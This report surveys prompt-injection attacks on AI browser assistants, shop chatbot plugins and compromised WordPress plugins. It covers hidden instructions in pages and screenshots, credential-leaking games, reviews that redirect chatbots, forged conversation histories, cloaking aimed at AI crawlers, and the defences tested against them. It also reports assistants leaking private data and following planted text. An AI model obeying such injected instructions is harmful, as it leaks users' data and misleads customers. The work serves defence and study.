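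Brave has a commercial interest in the dispute. It was developing agentic browsing for its own assistant, Leo, and said so at the top of the post. But it also published the test result that favoured Perplexity. Trail of Bits, which was working for Perplexity, had found much the same weakness.

### Brave's remedies and Willison's objection

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes:

- The browser should separate the user's instructions from the page's text when it sends them to the model, and always treat the page as untrusted.
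- Something independent of the model should check each planned action against what the user asked for.
- The user should have to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email.
- Agentic browsing should be isolated from ordinary browsing, so that nobody enters it by accident and a summary doesn't come with access to every account.

Willison objected to the first ("If only it were that easy!") because nobody had shown a convincing way to make a model tell the two kinds of text apart. He expected that the idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and couldn't be made safe. He also thought Brave was open to the same criticism, given its plans for Leo.

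The objection is strong against labelling alone, but Brave's proposal didn't depend on labelling. Chaikin and Sahib wrote that once the model has seen untrusted text, its output is potentially unsafe too. The other three remedies deal with that output.

Checking actions against the user's request would probably have caught the Comet attack, because summarising a Reddit thread gives no reason to open Gmail. Google has built a similar check into Chrome, where a separate model vets the agent's actions. The checker is also a language model, though, and Brave concedes that text on a page could target it too.

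Asking the user to confirm would have stopped the reply to Reddit if the user had read the request and refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that people will do this reliably, since earlier research found that users miss warnings and grow tired of them.

Isolation is the remedy that depends least on the model. According to Brave's help pages, its AI browsing runs in a separate profile with its own cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. Even if a comment completely fooled an assistant in that profile, Gmail would be logged out. The protection shrinks each time the user logs in to another account there, as many of the tasks that make an agentic browser useful require.

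Sahib said in a comment on the forum Hacker News that Brave knew of CaMeL, the approach Willison favours. Systems like CaMeL separate instructions from page text outside the model. One model plans the actions and never sees untrusted text, while a second reads the text but can't act. Zverev and colleagues adapted the idea to browsers. In their system, SPIDES, websites mark which parts of a page come from visitors, and the planning model sees a placeholder instead of each review or comment.

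SPIDES was tested under the harsh assumption that an attacker could dictate a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. It still blocked all 56 attacks on 28 test websites, while between 53% and 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks. However, it needs somebody to label the pages. It trusts unlabelled text on sites that the user has listed as trustworthy, so such a site would expose its visitors if its comments weren't marked as untrusted.

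OpenAI used several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's own website. The page doesn't list them.

### Instructions in screenshots and on other browsers

In October 2025, Brave published two more posts showing that the problem wasn't confined to Comet or to text in a page's code. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as faint blue letters on a yellow background, which a person would struggle to see. When a Comet user took a screenshot of the page and asked a question about it, the assistant extracted the words and followed them. Filtering the page's text doesn't prevent this attack, because the instructions are in an image.

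The same post describes an attack on a browser called Fellou, which resisted some hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted input. The user only had to tell the assistant to go to the attacker's page, without asking for a summary, because Fellou then sent the page's content to its model. Willison writes in a post on these findings that, in the demonstration, Fellou opened Gmail and put the subject line of the latest email in a web address on another site. He couldn't tell from Brave's post whether Perplexity or Fellou had fixed either problem.

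Opera eventually handled its case better. Chaikin and Sahib's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* describes an attack that hid instructions in completely transparent text on a web page. Following them, Opera's assistant opened the user's Opera account page and leaked the email address there. Brave reported this on 14 October. Opera closed the report as "Not Applicable" three days later, then said this was an accident, and had a fix in place by 21 October. Brave tested the fix and found it worked.

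Opera wrote that it had rated the flaw low-risk and dealt with it the same day. That can't be the day of Brave's first report, which came a week earlier. Neon was still in early access, so few people could have been exposed.

The attackers in the Fellou and Opera demonstrations controlled the whole website, which gave them more control than a Reddit commenter has. But a commenter could easily post the kind of visible text that worked against Fellou.

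### The puzzle that all six tools played

In June 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, named after the video game *BioShock*, whose main character is manipulated into believing a false reality. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. A user asked the assistant to play. After the assistant had accepted the game's rules, the final stage required it to fetch a code from another page.

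That page redirected to the user's private repository on GitHub, where the assistant copied login credentials and entered them in the game. All six tools did this: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The credentials were in a harmless text file that LayerX had set up for the test.

LayerX argues that the assistants abandoned their safety rules because they treated the situation as fiction. That may be right, but the redirect could explain part of the result. As in the Trail of Bits audit, the assistant opened what looked like another page of the same site and landed in one of the user's accounts. LayerX didn't report a test without the game, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also didn't report how many attempts it made.

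The test requires more from the user than Brave's did. A user who tells an assistant to win a game gives it a reason to follow the page's instructions, whereas Comet's user only wanted a summary. Still, no reasonable player would hand over a password to win, and none of the assistants stopped to check with the user.

LayerX had reported the attack to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't reply. Mascellino (2026) listed the same responses in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and had asked the companies for comment.

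LayerX recommends that assistants ask for confirmation before reading data from a logged-in account, while Brave's example was asking before sending an email. Asking before reading would interrupt users more often, but it would have stopped the Comet attack at the second step, before the assistant had anything to leak.

### Newer tests of Comet, Atlas and their rivals

The tests by Wang and colleagues, published in June 2026, come closest to repeating Brave's attack on later versions. In each run, the assistant first handled private information for the user, such as banking or airline details. The user then asked it to do a task on an imitation of Reddit or another public site, where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal that information. They counted a run as a leak only if the assistant wrote the exact data they had targeted.

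On the imitation Reddit, Comet leaked private information in 18 of 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 20 of 30 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, across ten kinds of information. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, also leaked it in 20 of 30. These rates are high for handwritten attacks that the researchers didn't refine against each browser. But the setting was easier for the attacker than Brave's. The information was already in the assistant's history, so the assistant didn't have to open any of the user's accounts to find it, and the user had often already asked it to post a comment.

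Attackers do much better when they can revise their wording. *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) tested seven models on 1,024 browsing tasks. The original planted instructions succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task and revisions after failures, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five.

The two strongest models were better at refusing to change anything on a site than at answering honestly. Attacks that required such a change, which would include posting a reply on Reddit, succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% of the time against GPT-5.5. The last step of the Comet attack has therefore become harder on these models, though an attacker with many attempts would still sometimes succeed.

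*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes a November test of whether planted text could make browser assistants give bad recommendations, rather than leak data. Researchers put the text on a review page and asked four assistants what to buy, 20 times for each type of attack. When the text was written as a safety warning, Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's product every time, Comet 12 times and OpenAI's Codex browser 4 times. When it was an ordinary instruction, Edge chose the product 4 times, and Comet and the Codex browser never did.

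Brave's assistant chose the attacker's product in every trial of both kinds. Brave's best protection against the theft it demonstrated on Comet is keeping the user's accounts in a separate profile. That doesn't help here, because the attacker only needs to change the assistant's answer, which doesn't require access to the user's accounts.

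## Customer reviews and the chatbots that online shops install as plugins

In the ChatGPT and Comet attacks, the assistant belonged to the person reading the page. Many online shops also run their own chatbots to answer customers' questions about products and orders. The software often collects information from the shop's web pages, which include customer reviews. Someone who posts a review can therefore put text into the context of a chatbot that other customers use, even if those customers never see the review.

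Kaya and colleagues studied 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites. They published the work in November 2025, and the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted it. The paper identifies the plugins by number, not name.

### Who uses these plugins

Seven of the plugins work only on WordPress and connect the website's server to a model provider such as OpenAI, through an account the site's owner pays for. The other ten work on any website and route each conversation through the plugin company's own servers, usually for a subscription fee. The researchers left out more expensive products such as Zendesk, which they considered less prone to the problems they were looking for.

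Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's code, so the researchers could count the sites that use them by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. They found 10,417 sites in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. Most belong to small businesses and organisations, but some belong to local governments, universities and international airports.

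The researchers visited 200 of the sites that had a marker and found a working chatbot on only 125. On 13 of the others, the owner's OpenAI account had run out of credit. An owner who hasn't noticed that the chatbot has stopped working probably wouldn't notice a slightly odd product recommendation either.

### How a review gets into the chatbot's stored knowledge

Fifteen of the 17 plugins include a scraper, a program that collects text from the site's pages so that the owner doesn't have to type it in. Kaya and colleagues installed the plugins on a test site and found that the scrapers mainly removed the code and kept all the visible text. The scrapers combined the shop's description of a bottle and a stranger's review of it into one block of text, without marking where the owner's words ended.

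Most of the plugins then store the text in chunks and use retrieval-augmented generation to give the model the chunks that best match a customer's question. The second most popular plugin can also copy the whole page the customer has open, in which case a new review could reach the model immediately.

A planted review lasts longer than the blog comment that Tenable's researchers left for ChatGPT, because the chatbot keeps a stored copy. If the shop deletes the review from its product page, the copy remains until the plugin scrapes the page again or someone removes the entry. Many plugins scrape on a schedule, which should eventually clear out deleted reviews but also brings in new ones without anyone checking them. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists product reviews and support tickets as ways into a chatbot's stored knowledge, and notes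 that one planted item can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

The owner would also have trouble finding the cause. Only two of the 15 plugins show the retrieved text in the owner's dashboard. The others show what the customer asked and what the chatbot answered, so an owner could see that the chatbot had praised a rival's product but not which review caused this. With five of these plugins, a technically minded owner could find the text in the model provider's logs.

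### The test on a hundred real shops

To find out how often reviews reach a working chatbot, Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular plugin. They looked for signs that the chatbots had already taken in reviews written by ordinary customers, and planted nothing themselves.

Of the 100 shops, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of those 36 shops' chatbots up to five questions, such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen of the chatbots, or 36%, answered with specific details from the reviews.

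The researchers think, with good reason, that this understates the problem. Some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers but may still have had the reviews in their context. The test also didn't cover guest posts, social media feeds or support threads, which can bring strangers' text into a site too. But all 100 shops used the same plugin, and with a sample of that size, the true share among that plugin's shops could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

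The result estimates P(read | planted), the chance that an AI system reads planted text once it is on the page. It doesn't measure how often the chatbots would have obeyed such text. An earlier, smaller check by members of the same team found something closer to an actual attack. *Wild Chatbots*, a research poster by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reports that two of 28 sites were at risk and that the check found "one example of poisoning". The poster doesn't describe the example, so it could have been a planted instruction or false information.

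### A review that advertises a competitor

To test whether a chatbot would obey instructions in a review, Kaya and colleagues built a simulated shop chatbot from 35 product pages belonging to Nalgene, which sells reusable water bottles. They gave it a web search tool, with nearly the same instructions that the most popular plugin supplies by default.

The planted review praised one of the bottles by name. It also contained an instruction for the chatbot to search for Hydro Flask, a competing brand, and summarise the results with links before doing anything else. The attacker in this scenario is a company using a rival's chatbot to promote its own product. The simulated customer asked about the Nalgene bottle. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot ran the search for Hydro Flask and included the links in its answer.

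They repeated this with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied three things that a plugin maker or shop owner controls:

- where the plugin puts the retrieved text in the model's context
- whether it wraps that text in tags that mark it as data
- how strict the chatbot's system prompt is

They ran each combination ten times, which comes to 2,940 runs in total.

The system prompts came from real shops. The basic prompt, close to a template that 36% of the examined chatbots used, instructed the chatbot to act as a sales agent and gave it few limits. The stricter prompt came from a template that 33% used and instructed the chatbot not to do anything outside its role. A third version also banned programming, which made little difference here because the review contained no programming request.

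The review named the bottle so that the software would retrieve the review when a customer asked about that bottle. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much retrieval matters, using Amazon product descriptions instead of reviews. When they gave the model a description with a blunt instruction added, the product made the top three recommendations 41% to 46% of the time. When the description first had to compete with others for retrieval, the figure fell to about 15%, largely because the added text made it a worse match for the shopper's search.

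Planted text that another AI model had revised over several rounds did better, still succeeding in 40% to 54% of cases under the same conditions. Yin and colleagues tested only one small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it is easy to fool. Their shoppers were also searching among many similar products, whereas the Nalgene customer named the exact bottle in a shop with 35 pages. A review on a small shop's website probably reaches the model much more easily than a listing on Amazon.

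### What changed the success rate

The table gives the average success rate across the models that Kaya and colleagues tested.

| Where the plugin puts the retrieved text | Basic prompt, no tags | Basic prompt, tags | Stricter prompt, no tags | Stricter prompt, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the system prompt | 41% | 39% | 35% | 30% |
| In a separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 38% | 8% | 24% | 2% |
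| In a user message | 31% | 24% | 38% | 31% |
| In an assistant message | 15% | 18% | 10% | 21% |
| In a tool message | 13% | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The tool role was the safest place overall. The row for separate system messages has better figures with tags, 8% and 2%, but it isn't directly comparable with the others because Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message. The OpenAI models on their own did better still with tagged tool messages, at 4% under the basic prompt and zero under the stricter one.

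Even a low success rate can affect many people because the review stays in the chatbot's store. Suppose 20 customers a day ask about the bottle and the review remains for 30 days. About 36 of those 600 customers would get an advertisement for the competitor at a success rate of 6%, and about 246 would at 41%.

Results varied widely between models. With the stricter prompt and the tool role, eight of the 11 models never followed the review, with or without tags. Nearly all the successful injections were against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the remaining three were against GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the review in about half of all its tool-role runs. When the text arrived in a user message, each Gemini 2.5 model followed it in all 60 runs.

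Claude Haiku 3.5 never followed the instruction in the review in 240 runs. This doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because the same model was easy to fool in a separate test where the attacker talked to the chatbot directly. It was one of the less capable models in the study, and may have been less likely to act on an extra instruction buried in a product page.

Tags are easy to add, and Kaya and colleagues recommend that every plugin use them. In their tests, tags usually helped the OpenAI models but made some other results worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the review in all 30 runs when the text arrived untagged in an assistant message, but followed it in 26 of 30 when the same text was tagged. A plugin maker who adds tags would need to test them on the model the shop uses.

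The stricter prompt lowered the average in most rows but raised it for GPT-4o. When the review arrived in a user message, GPT-4o never followed it under the basic prompt but did so in 18 of 20 runs under the stricter one. One possible reason is that the stricter template includes an instruction to rely exclusively on the supplied material, which in this case included the review.

In a smaller set of trials, blunt commands were sometimes four times as effective as the more elaborate text in the main experiment. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions worked worst, probably because companies train their models to resist that well-known phrase.

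### Why the system role undoes the model's training

Training a model to rank roles protects a shop only if the plugin puts each piece of text under the right role. Kaya and colleagues found that only one of the 15 plugins that scrape text put it under the tool role. Three used the user role, four the assistant role and seven the system role.

Those seven include the two most popular plugins, and together they account for nearly three-quarters of the sites found in April 2025. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers couldn't see the messages sent to the model, so they told the chatbot to report the role five times and took the majority answer. This method gave correct answers when they checked it, but it is less certain than reading the messages.

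A plugin maker may have an innocent reason for putting product information in the system role. Doing so keeps it next to the shop's instructions and makes the model more likely to use it. But the model also becomes more likely to use everything else in the same chunk. If a review comes at the end of the system prompt, the plugin is presenting it to the model as the last thing the shop's owner wrote.

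The usual training can't help with this and may make it worse, because it doesn't teach the model to be suspicious of the system prompt itself. Kaya and colleagues describe this as a distribution shift, meaning that the model meets a situation unlike the ones it trained on, and changing one label is enough to cause it.

Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instructions in a review in 49 of 60 runs when the review came at the end of the system prompt, but in only 5 of 180 when the same text came in an assistant, user or tool message. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were also much more vulnerable when the review was in the system prompt, while the smaller GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash never followed a review placed there. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at picking up additional instructions in a system prompt. If they are right, a shop that upgrades to a better model without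 updating its plugin could become easier to attack.

More recent training, such as Guo and colleagues' work on GPT-5-Mini, also depends on correct labels. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that GPT-5.5 refused a malicious request in tool output but carried it out once the surrounding software relabelled it as a user message.

Correct labels don't fully solve the problem either, because a review can exploit role confusion by imitating a message from a higher role. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) calls this role spoofing.

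### Newer models

The models in the water-bottle experiment all date from 2025 or earlier. More recent tests have used AI agents with access to files and many tools instead of shop chatbots, so their success rates can't be compared directly with those in the table. These tests suggest that the large gaps between models have persisted.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection published in October, found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 3.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate for GPT-5-Nano, a small and cheap model, was 8.4%, lower than for either of the larger GPT models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) used harder attacks on agents and reported success rates of 66.2% for GPT-5.2, 58.1% for GPT-5.4, 56.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's rate was 12.6% in the first benchmark and 58.1% in the second,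 so a single percentage reflects the test as well as the model.

*INFUSE* reports that GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried it out alongside the real work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. A shop chatbot that responded this way to the Nalgene review would describe the bottle accurately and add links to a competitor, and the customer would have little reason to suspect anything.

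Attackers can also use reviews to target AI agents that visit a shop on a customer's behalf. In one scenario from the benchmark *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a user asks an agent to write a product review based on recent comments. One of those comments is disguised as a safety alert and contains an instruction for automated assistants to repeat a false claim that the product is contaminated. An agent that complies posts the claim publicly under the user's name, and the seller suffers most of the damage.

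### How much a shop's chatbot can do

The water-bottle attack works only on chatbots that can search the web, and Kaya and colleagues found few that could. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025. By April, the researchers had found 144 chatbots with at least one tool switched on among the roughly 7,600 sites using the plugin. Of these chatbots, 43 could search the web, 40 could handle bookings through the scheduling service Calendly, and 10 could send notifications to the owner's staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

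Another 42 had tools that the shops had built. The researchers didn't test these tools because doing so could have changed real orders or accounts, but leaked descriptions suggested that some could look up orders, recover passwords or write emails. A planted review that triggered one of them could do much more harm than one that produced an advertisement for a water bottle.

A planted review could still distort what a chatbot without tools tells the customer, for example by inventing a defect or a discount. The experiment didn't measure this distortion, which would also be hard to define because a chatbot that repeats a false review may just be summarising what customers wrote.

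### Two remedies that a plugin maker could add

The cheapest change is to put retrieved text in a tool message. Kaya and colleagues also built two defences they thought small plugin companies could afford.

UGCBuster finds the parts of a page that visitors wrote. Websites usually keep reviews and comments in their own containers in the page's code, so the program groups text by its position in that code and asks a language model to look for signs of user-generated content, such as usernames, dates, and questions followed by answers. It then merges the matching parts into the largest containers that hold only such content and gives the developer a list with examples and confidence scores. The developer can leave those sections out of the chatbot's data store or handle them more strictly.

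The researchers checked UGCBuster by hand on three pages from each of ten real shops, including some with outdated or irregular code. It found the right containers every time and wrongly flagged one other section. It cost about $0.05 a page, so a shop with 1,000 product pages would pay around $50 for a full check.

Leaving out the reviews also makes the chatbot less useful to customers, because it can't answer questions about what other buyers thought. Like the chatbot, UGCBuster is a language model that reads text from strangers, so an attacker could try to write a review that it misclassifies as the shop's own words. The conference's reviewers raised a similar concern, saying it was unclear how well either defence would work against strong attackers who adapt to it.

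Separating visitors' text has a large advantage over cleaning up a page's code because it works on visible text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested older open models on 6,200 pages made to resemble social media posts. Removing hidden text and odd characters, and requiring the model to cite a passage for every sentence, cut the average success rate of attacks from 24.9% to 4.7%. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used instructions in ordinary visible text, the kind a customer review contains.

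Filters that look for suspicious wording also have trouble with reviews and product text. Yin and colleagues found that Prompt Guard, a ready-made detector from Meta, caught most of the blunt instructions but almost none of those that an AI model had refined. A version they trained on examples of these attacks caught nearly all of them. But when about one product description in ten was malicious, roughly 29% of the descriptions it flagged were harmless.

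Kaya and colleagues' other remedy is to add explicit rules to the instructions that tell a chatbot when to use a tool. These instructions usually come from a template, and the templates did not cover attempts to misuse the tool. The researchers had a language model rewrite them with these rules. Some rules applied to any tool, such as ignoring text that tells the chatbot to call the tool or change what it sends. Others were specific, such as allowing notifications only to one fixed channel and about a fixed list of topics. When the researchers repeated their experiments, attack success rates fell by 40% to 75%.

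That is a relative reduction, so an attack that had worked 40% of the time would still work 10% to 25% of the time. The gain is still worth a few extra sentences, especially because stricter system prompts did little to stop tool misuse when attackers talked to the chatbot directly. But the rules are only text, and the model may not follow them. A shop is better protected if the software around the model limits what a review can cause the chatbot to do.

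### Forged conversations and ordinary security flaws

Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, had a different weakness that an attacker could exploit without posting a review. With each new message, the customer's browser sent the earlier conversation back to the server, and the plugin didn't check whether anyone had altered it. A visitor could therefore invent earlier messages, including system messages in most cases. On 300 live chatbots, asking for the system prompt worked 1% of the time, compared with 56% after a forged system message. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, the train operator Eurostar had a similar flaw in its chatbot but had not connected the chatbot to its customer database.

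Chatbot plugins also have the same kinds of security flaws as other website software. Kaya and colleagues found four plugins that exposed the site owner's system prompt in plain text, and one, used on more than 130 sites, that exposed the secret key to the owner's OpenAI account. Anyone who copied the key could have run up charges on that account.

Some of these flaws let a stranger attack the owner through the chat window. In *Taking over AI chatbots*, Robinson describes a WordPress plugin called SmartSearch WP that stored whatever visitors typed in its chat logs without checking it. A visitor could type code that would run in the owner's browser when the owner opened the logs. Robinson's team used this to steal the account key. SmartSearch WP had only about 30 active installations, and its makers have fixed the flaw. The team also found two flaws in AI Engine, which had 70,000 installations,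 but an attacker would have needed an administrator's account to use them. Its makers fixed those as well.

Attackers can also target a chatbot's logs. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15106* (2026) describes a flaw in the WordPress plugin WPBot that let anyone delete its chat records without logging in. Version 8.5.7 fixed the flaw in July 2026. Before then, an attacker could have used it to erase evidence of what a chatbot had told customers.

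### How the plugin makers responded

Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-conversation flaw to all eight affected plugin makers in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its own servers, where visitors can't edit it. It had also introduced stricter system prompts that specifically banned programming, probably because people had been using shops' chatbots to write code for free.

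The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the flaw but kept the feature, saying "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". It added a warning to the owner's logs whenever someone forges a message. The other plugins had not addressed forged messages by the time the paper came out. Another maker quickly stopped its plugin from exposing the system prompt. The maker of the plugin that leaked OpenAI keys only partly fixed the leak, even after a reminder.

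Reporting a flaw can also go badly for the people who report it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Pen Test Partners, the security company that examined Eurostar's chatbot, said it was told its actions could be viewed as blackmail.

The researchers told only the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from reviews, and neither had addressed it when the paper appeared. Their plugins were on about 11,000 of the 17,474 sites, and both put retrieved text under the system role. The difference in response may depend on whether site owners notice the damage. Owners get a larger bill from OpenAI when strangers use their chatbot to write code, but may only lose a sale when it recommends a competitor.

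## Hijacked WordPress plugins and the text they can show only to machines

WordPress plugins are programs that a site's owner installs and that run on the site's server, with access to its pages, files and database. This lets a plugin do far more than a stranger can by posting a review that reaches a shop's chatbot. Someone who takes control of a popular plugin can change thousands of sites at once, possibly without any of their owners noticing.

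### What a plugin can do that a comment can't

A comment appears in one place on one page. NexterWP, a company that sells WordPress tools, describes an unmoderated comment as "arbitrary text on your domain", but site owners can hold comments for approval, restrict their formatting and delete them.

A plugin can add a sentence to any page, including in the middle of an article the owner wrote. It can store the sentence in the site's database or fetch it from another server each time someone requests the page. If the plugin fetches the sentence, the owner would not find it by searching the database.

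A plugin can cloak text by checking the user agent, a line in every request that identifies the visitor's software. Google's search crawler, for example, sends "Googlebot", and the software that opens pages for ChatGPT sends "ChatGPT-User".

UGCBuster and SPIDES, two of the defences described in earlier sections, would not help against a hijacked plugin. Both rely on separating visitors' text from the owner's, and a sentence that a plugin inserts into an article looks like the owner's.

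Attackers have been hijacking plugins for years to make money from search spam. Wordfence's *Developer Accounts Compromised Due to Credential Reuse in WordPress.org Supply Chain Attack* (2024) describes a supply-chain attack, in which attackers compromise a supplier to reach its customers. The attackers got into plugin developers' accounts and added spam to the footers of websites. The attack could have affected roughly 35,000 sites.

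### The sale of Essential Plugin

Essential Plugin, a small company founded by a team in India, made more than 30 free WordPress plugins, such as countdown timers and image sliders. By late 2024 its revenue had fallen by 35% to 45%, and one of the founders put it up for sale on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses. A buyer known only as "Kris", with a background in search marketing, cryptocurrency and online gambling, bought it for a six-figure sum in early 2025.

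anchor.host (2026), a blog by someone who maintains WordPress sites for clients, pieced together the rest from backups and old versions of the plugins. On 8 August 2025, the new owner's first change to the code added 191 lines to the countdown timer. The release note mentioned only a compatibility check. The new lines contained a backdoor, a hidden way in, which let the company's server run functions of its choice on any site with the plugin.

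Nothing happened for eight months, until the server began sending out malicious files on 5 and 6 April 2026. On the client site that anchor.host examined, the plugin downloaded a file whose name differed by one letter from a genuine WordPress file's. This file added a block of code to wp-config.php, the settings file that WordPress loads for every page.

The added code fetched spam links, redirects and fake pages from the attackers' server and showed them only to Googlebot, so the site looked normal to its owner and visitors. The code looked up the server's address in a smart contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which let the attackers move to a new address if anyone shut down the old one.

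WordPress.org, which runs the official plugin directory, closed all 31 of the company's plugins on 7 April and forced an update onto the affected sites the next day. The update stopped the plugins from contacting the server but didn't change wp-config.php, so sites that already had the extra code kept serving spam to Googlebot after the update.

It is unclear how many sites this happened to. The plugins had hundreds of thousands of active installations in total, but that is the number of sites the attackers could have reached. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* (2026) presents the attack as lasting six hours and 44 minutes. That figure comes from anchor.host's work on one client's site, and it is the period in which the code must have arrived there. The server may have been sending files to other sites for longer.

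### The same code with different text

Sucuri's *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026) explains how this kind of cloaking worked on another hacked site. The malicious code compared each visitor's user agent with a list of search crawlers, including Googlebot, Bingbot and Baiduspider. When it found a match, it fetched spam from the attackers' server and sent that instead of loading the real site. Other visitors got the real site.

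To target AI assistants, an attacker would need to change the list of names and the text. The names are easy to find because AI companies publish them so that site owners can decide whether to let their software in. The text would have to be subtler than a page of casino links, which would look odd to someone who had asked for a summary. An attacker could send the genuine article with an instruction added, then change that instruction on the remote server without touching the hacked site again.

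Researchers have used sites they controlled to show that cloaking works against AI systems. Tenable's page about the LLM Ninjas is one example. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. The site showed people an ordinary portfolio but gave AI tools a profile calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur". Atlas and other tools repeated the false profile.

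SPLX, an AI security company, also asked Atlas to rank five invented job candidates from their online résumés. One candidate's site gave AI visitors a version of her résumé with grander job titles and more leadership experience. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and put her first. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés people would see, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores stayed the same.

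Neither of SPLX's pages needed a planted instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions on web pages wouldn't protect it against a false résumé.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested cloaking that showed an instruction only to AI agents. People who visited the test site saw technical documentation, but AI agents saw a page asking them to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding tool Cursor complied when running each of the three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are old models, and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. Cloaking hides planted text from people but doesn't make a model more likely to obey it, so newer models' better resistance should still help.

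A hijacked plugin that checks the user agent would also miss some assistants. A sidebar assistant can read the page the user's browser has already loaded, so the server may receive only an ordinary browser request. The plugin could still reach that assistant by sending the planted text to every visitor and using the page's styling to hide it from people.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) hid three instructions this way on a fake council page, and all three reached the model as ordinary text.

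### An altered script and a poisoned banner

Two attacks in the summer of 2026 reached WordPress sites without changing the plugins installed on them.

OptinMonster, which adds sign-up forms and pop-ups to websites, loads a script from its maker's delivery network, the servers that distribute its files. On 12 June, attackers altered that script and the one for a sister product, TrustPulse. According to OptinMonster's *Security Incident* (2026), the attackers had broken into the company's marketing website server through a known flaw in another plugin, UpdraftPlus, and found a key to the delivery network there. They also altered the script for PushEngage, another product owned by the parent company, Awesome Motive.

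The altered scripts did nothing to ordinary visitors. When a logged-in administrator opened a page, the scripts used that person's session to create a new administrator account and install a plugin that hid itself from the dashboard. The attackers could then run any code on the site.

Sansec's *OptinMonster supply chain attack hits 1.2 million sites* (2026) counts the sites that used the three products. Far fewer were probably compromised, because an administrator had to be logged in while the altered script was being served. OptinMonster said this lasted a few hours for its own script and TrustPulse's, but Sansec found the PushEngage script still infected on the evening of 13 June. The security company Patchstack blocked 271 attempts to create rogue administrator accounts across 13 sites on 14 and 15 June.

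In August, attackers used promotional banners to get into sites running plugins from BdThemes. Mascellino (2026), in *WordPress Plugins Compromised Without a Single File Change*, explains that seven of the company's plugins fetched the banners from its servers and displayed them in the administrator's dashboard. Since March, a mistake in the plugins' code had allowed text in the banner data to run as a script. The attackers got into the storage that held the banner data and replaced the data with their own.

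The result was much the same as with OptinMonster. When an administrator opened the dashboard, the script created a new administrator account and installed a fake plugin. The attackers also hid the new accounts from the list of users and adjusted the user count to match. Wordfence linked the attack to the group behind the OptinMonster attack.

The BdThemes flaw had an official severity rating of 5.4 out of 10, or medium. That may have been reasonable for the coding mistake alone, but the consequences were severe once someone controlled the data. Rankiteo's *BdThemes*, a summary of news coverage, reports that one of the plugins has more than 100,000 active installations and that the number of compromised sites is unclear.

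| | Essential Plugin | OptinMonster, TrustPulse and PushEngage | BdThemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | Bought the plugins | Stole a key to the delivery network | Gained access to the company's storage |
| What they changed | The plugins' code | Scripts that sites load from the maker | Data for banners in the dashboard |
| What set it off | A file from the company's server | A logged-in administrator opening a page | A logged-in administrator opening the dashboard |
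| What they gained | Control of the site's code, which they used for spam | A hidden administrator and a backdoor | A hidden administrator and a backdoor |
| Sites at risk | Hundreds of thousands of installations | Up to 1.2 million sites | Seven plugins, one with over 100,000 installations |

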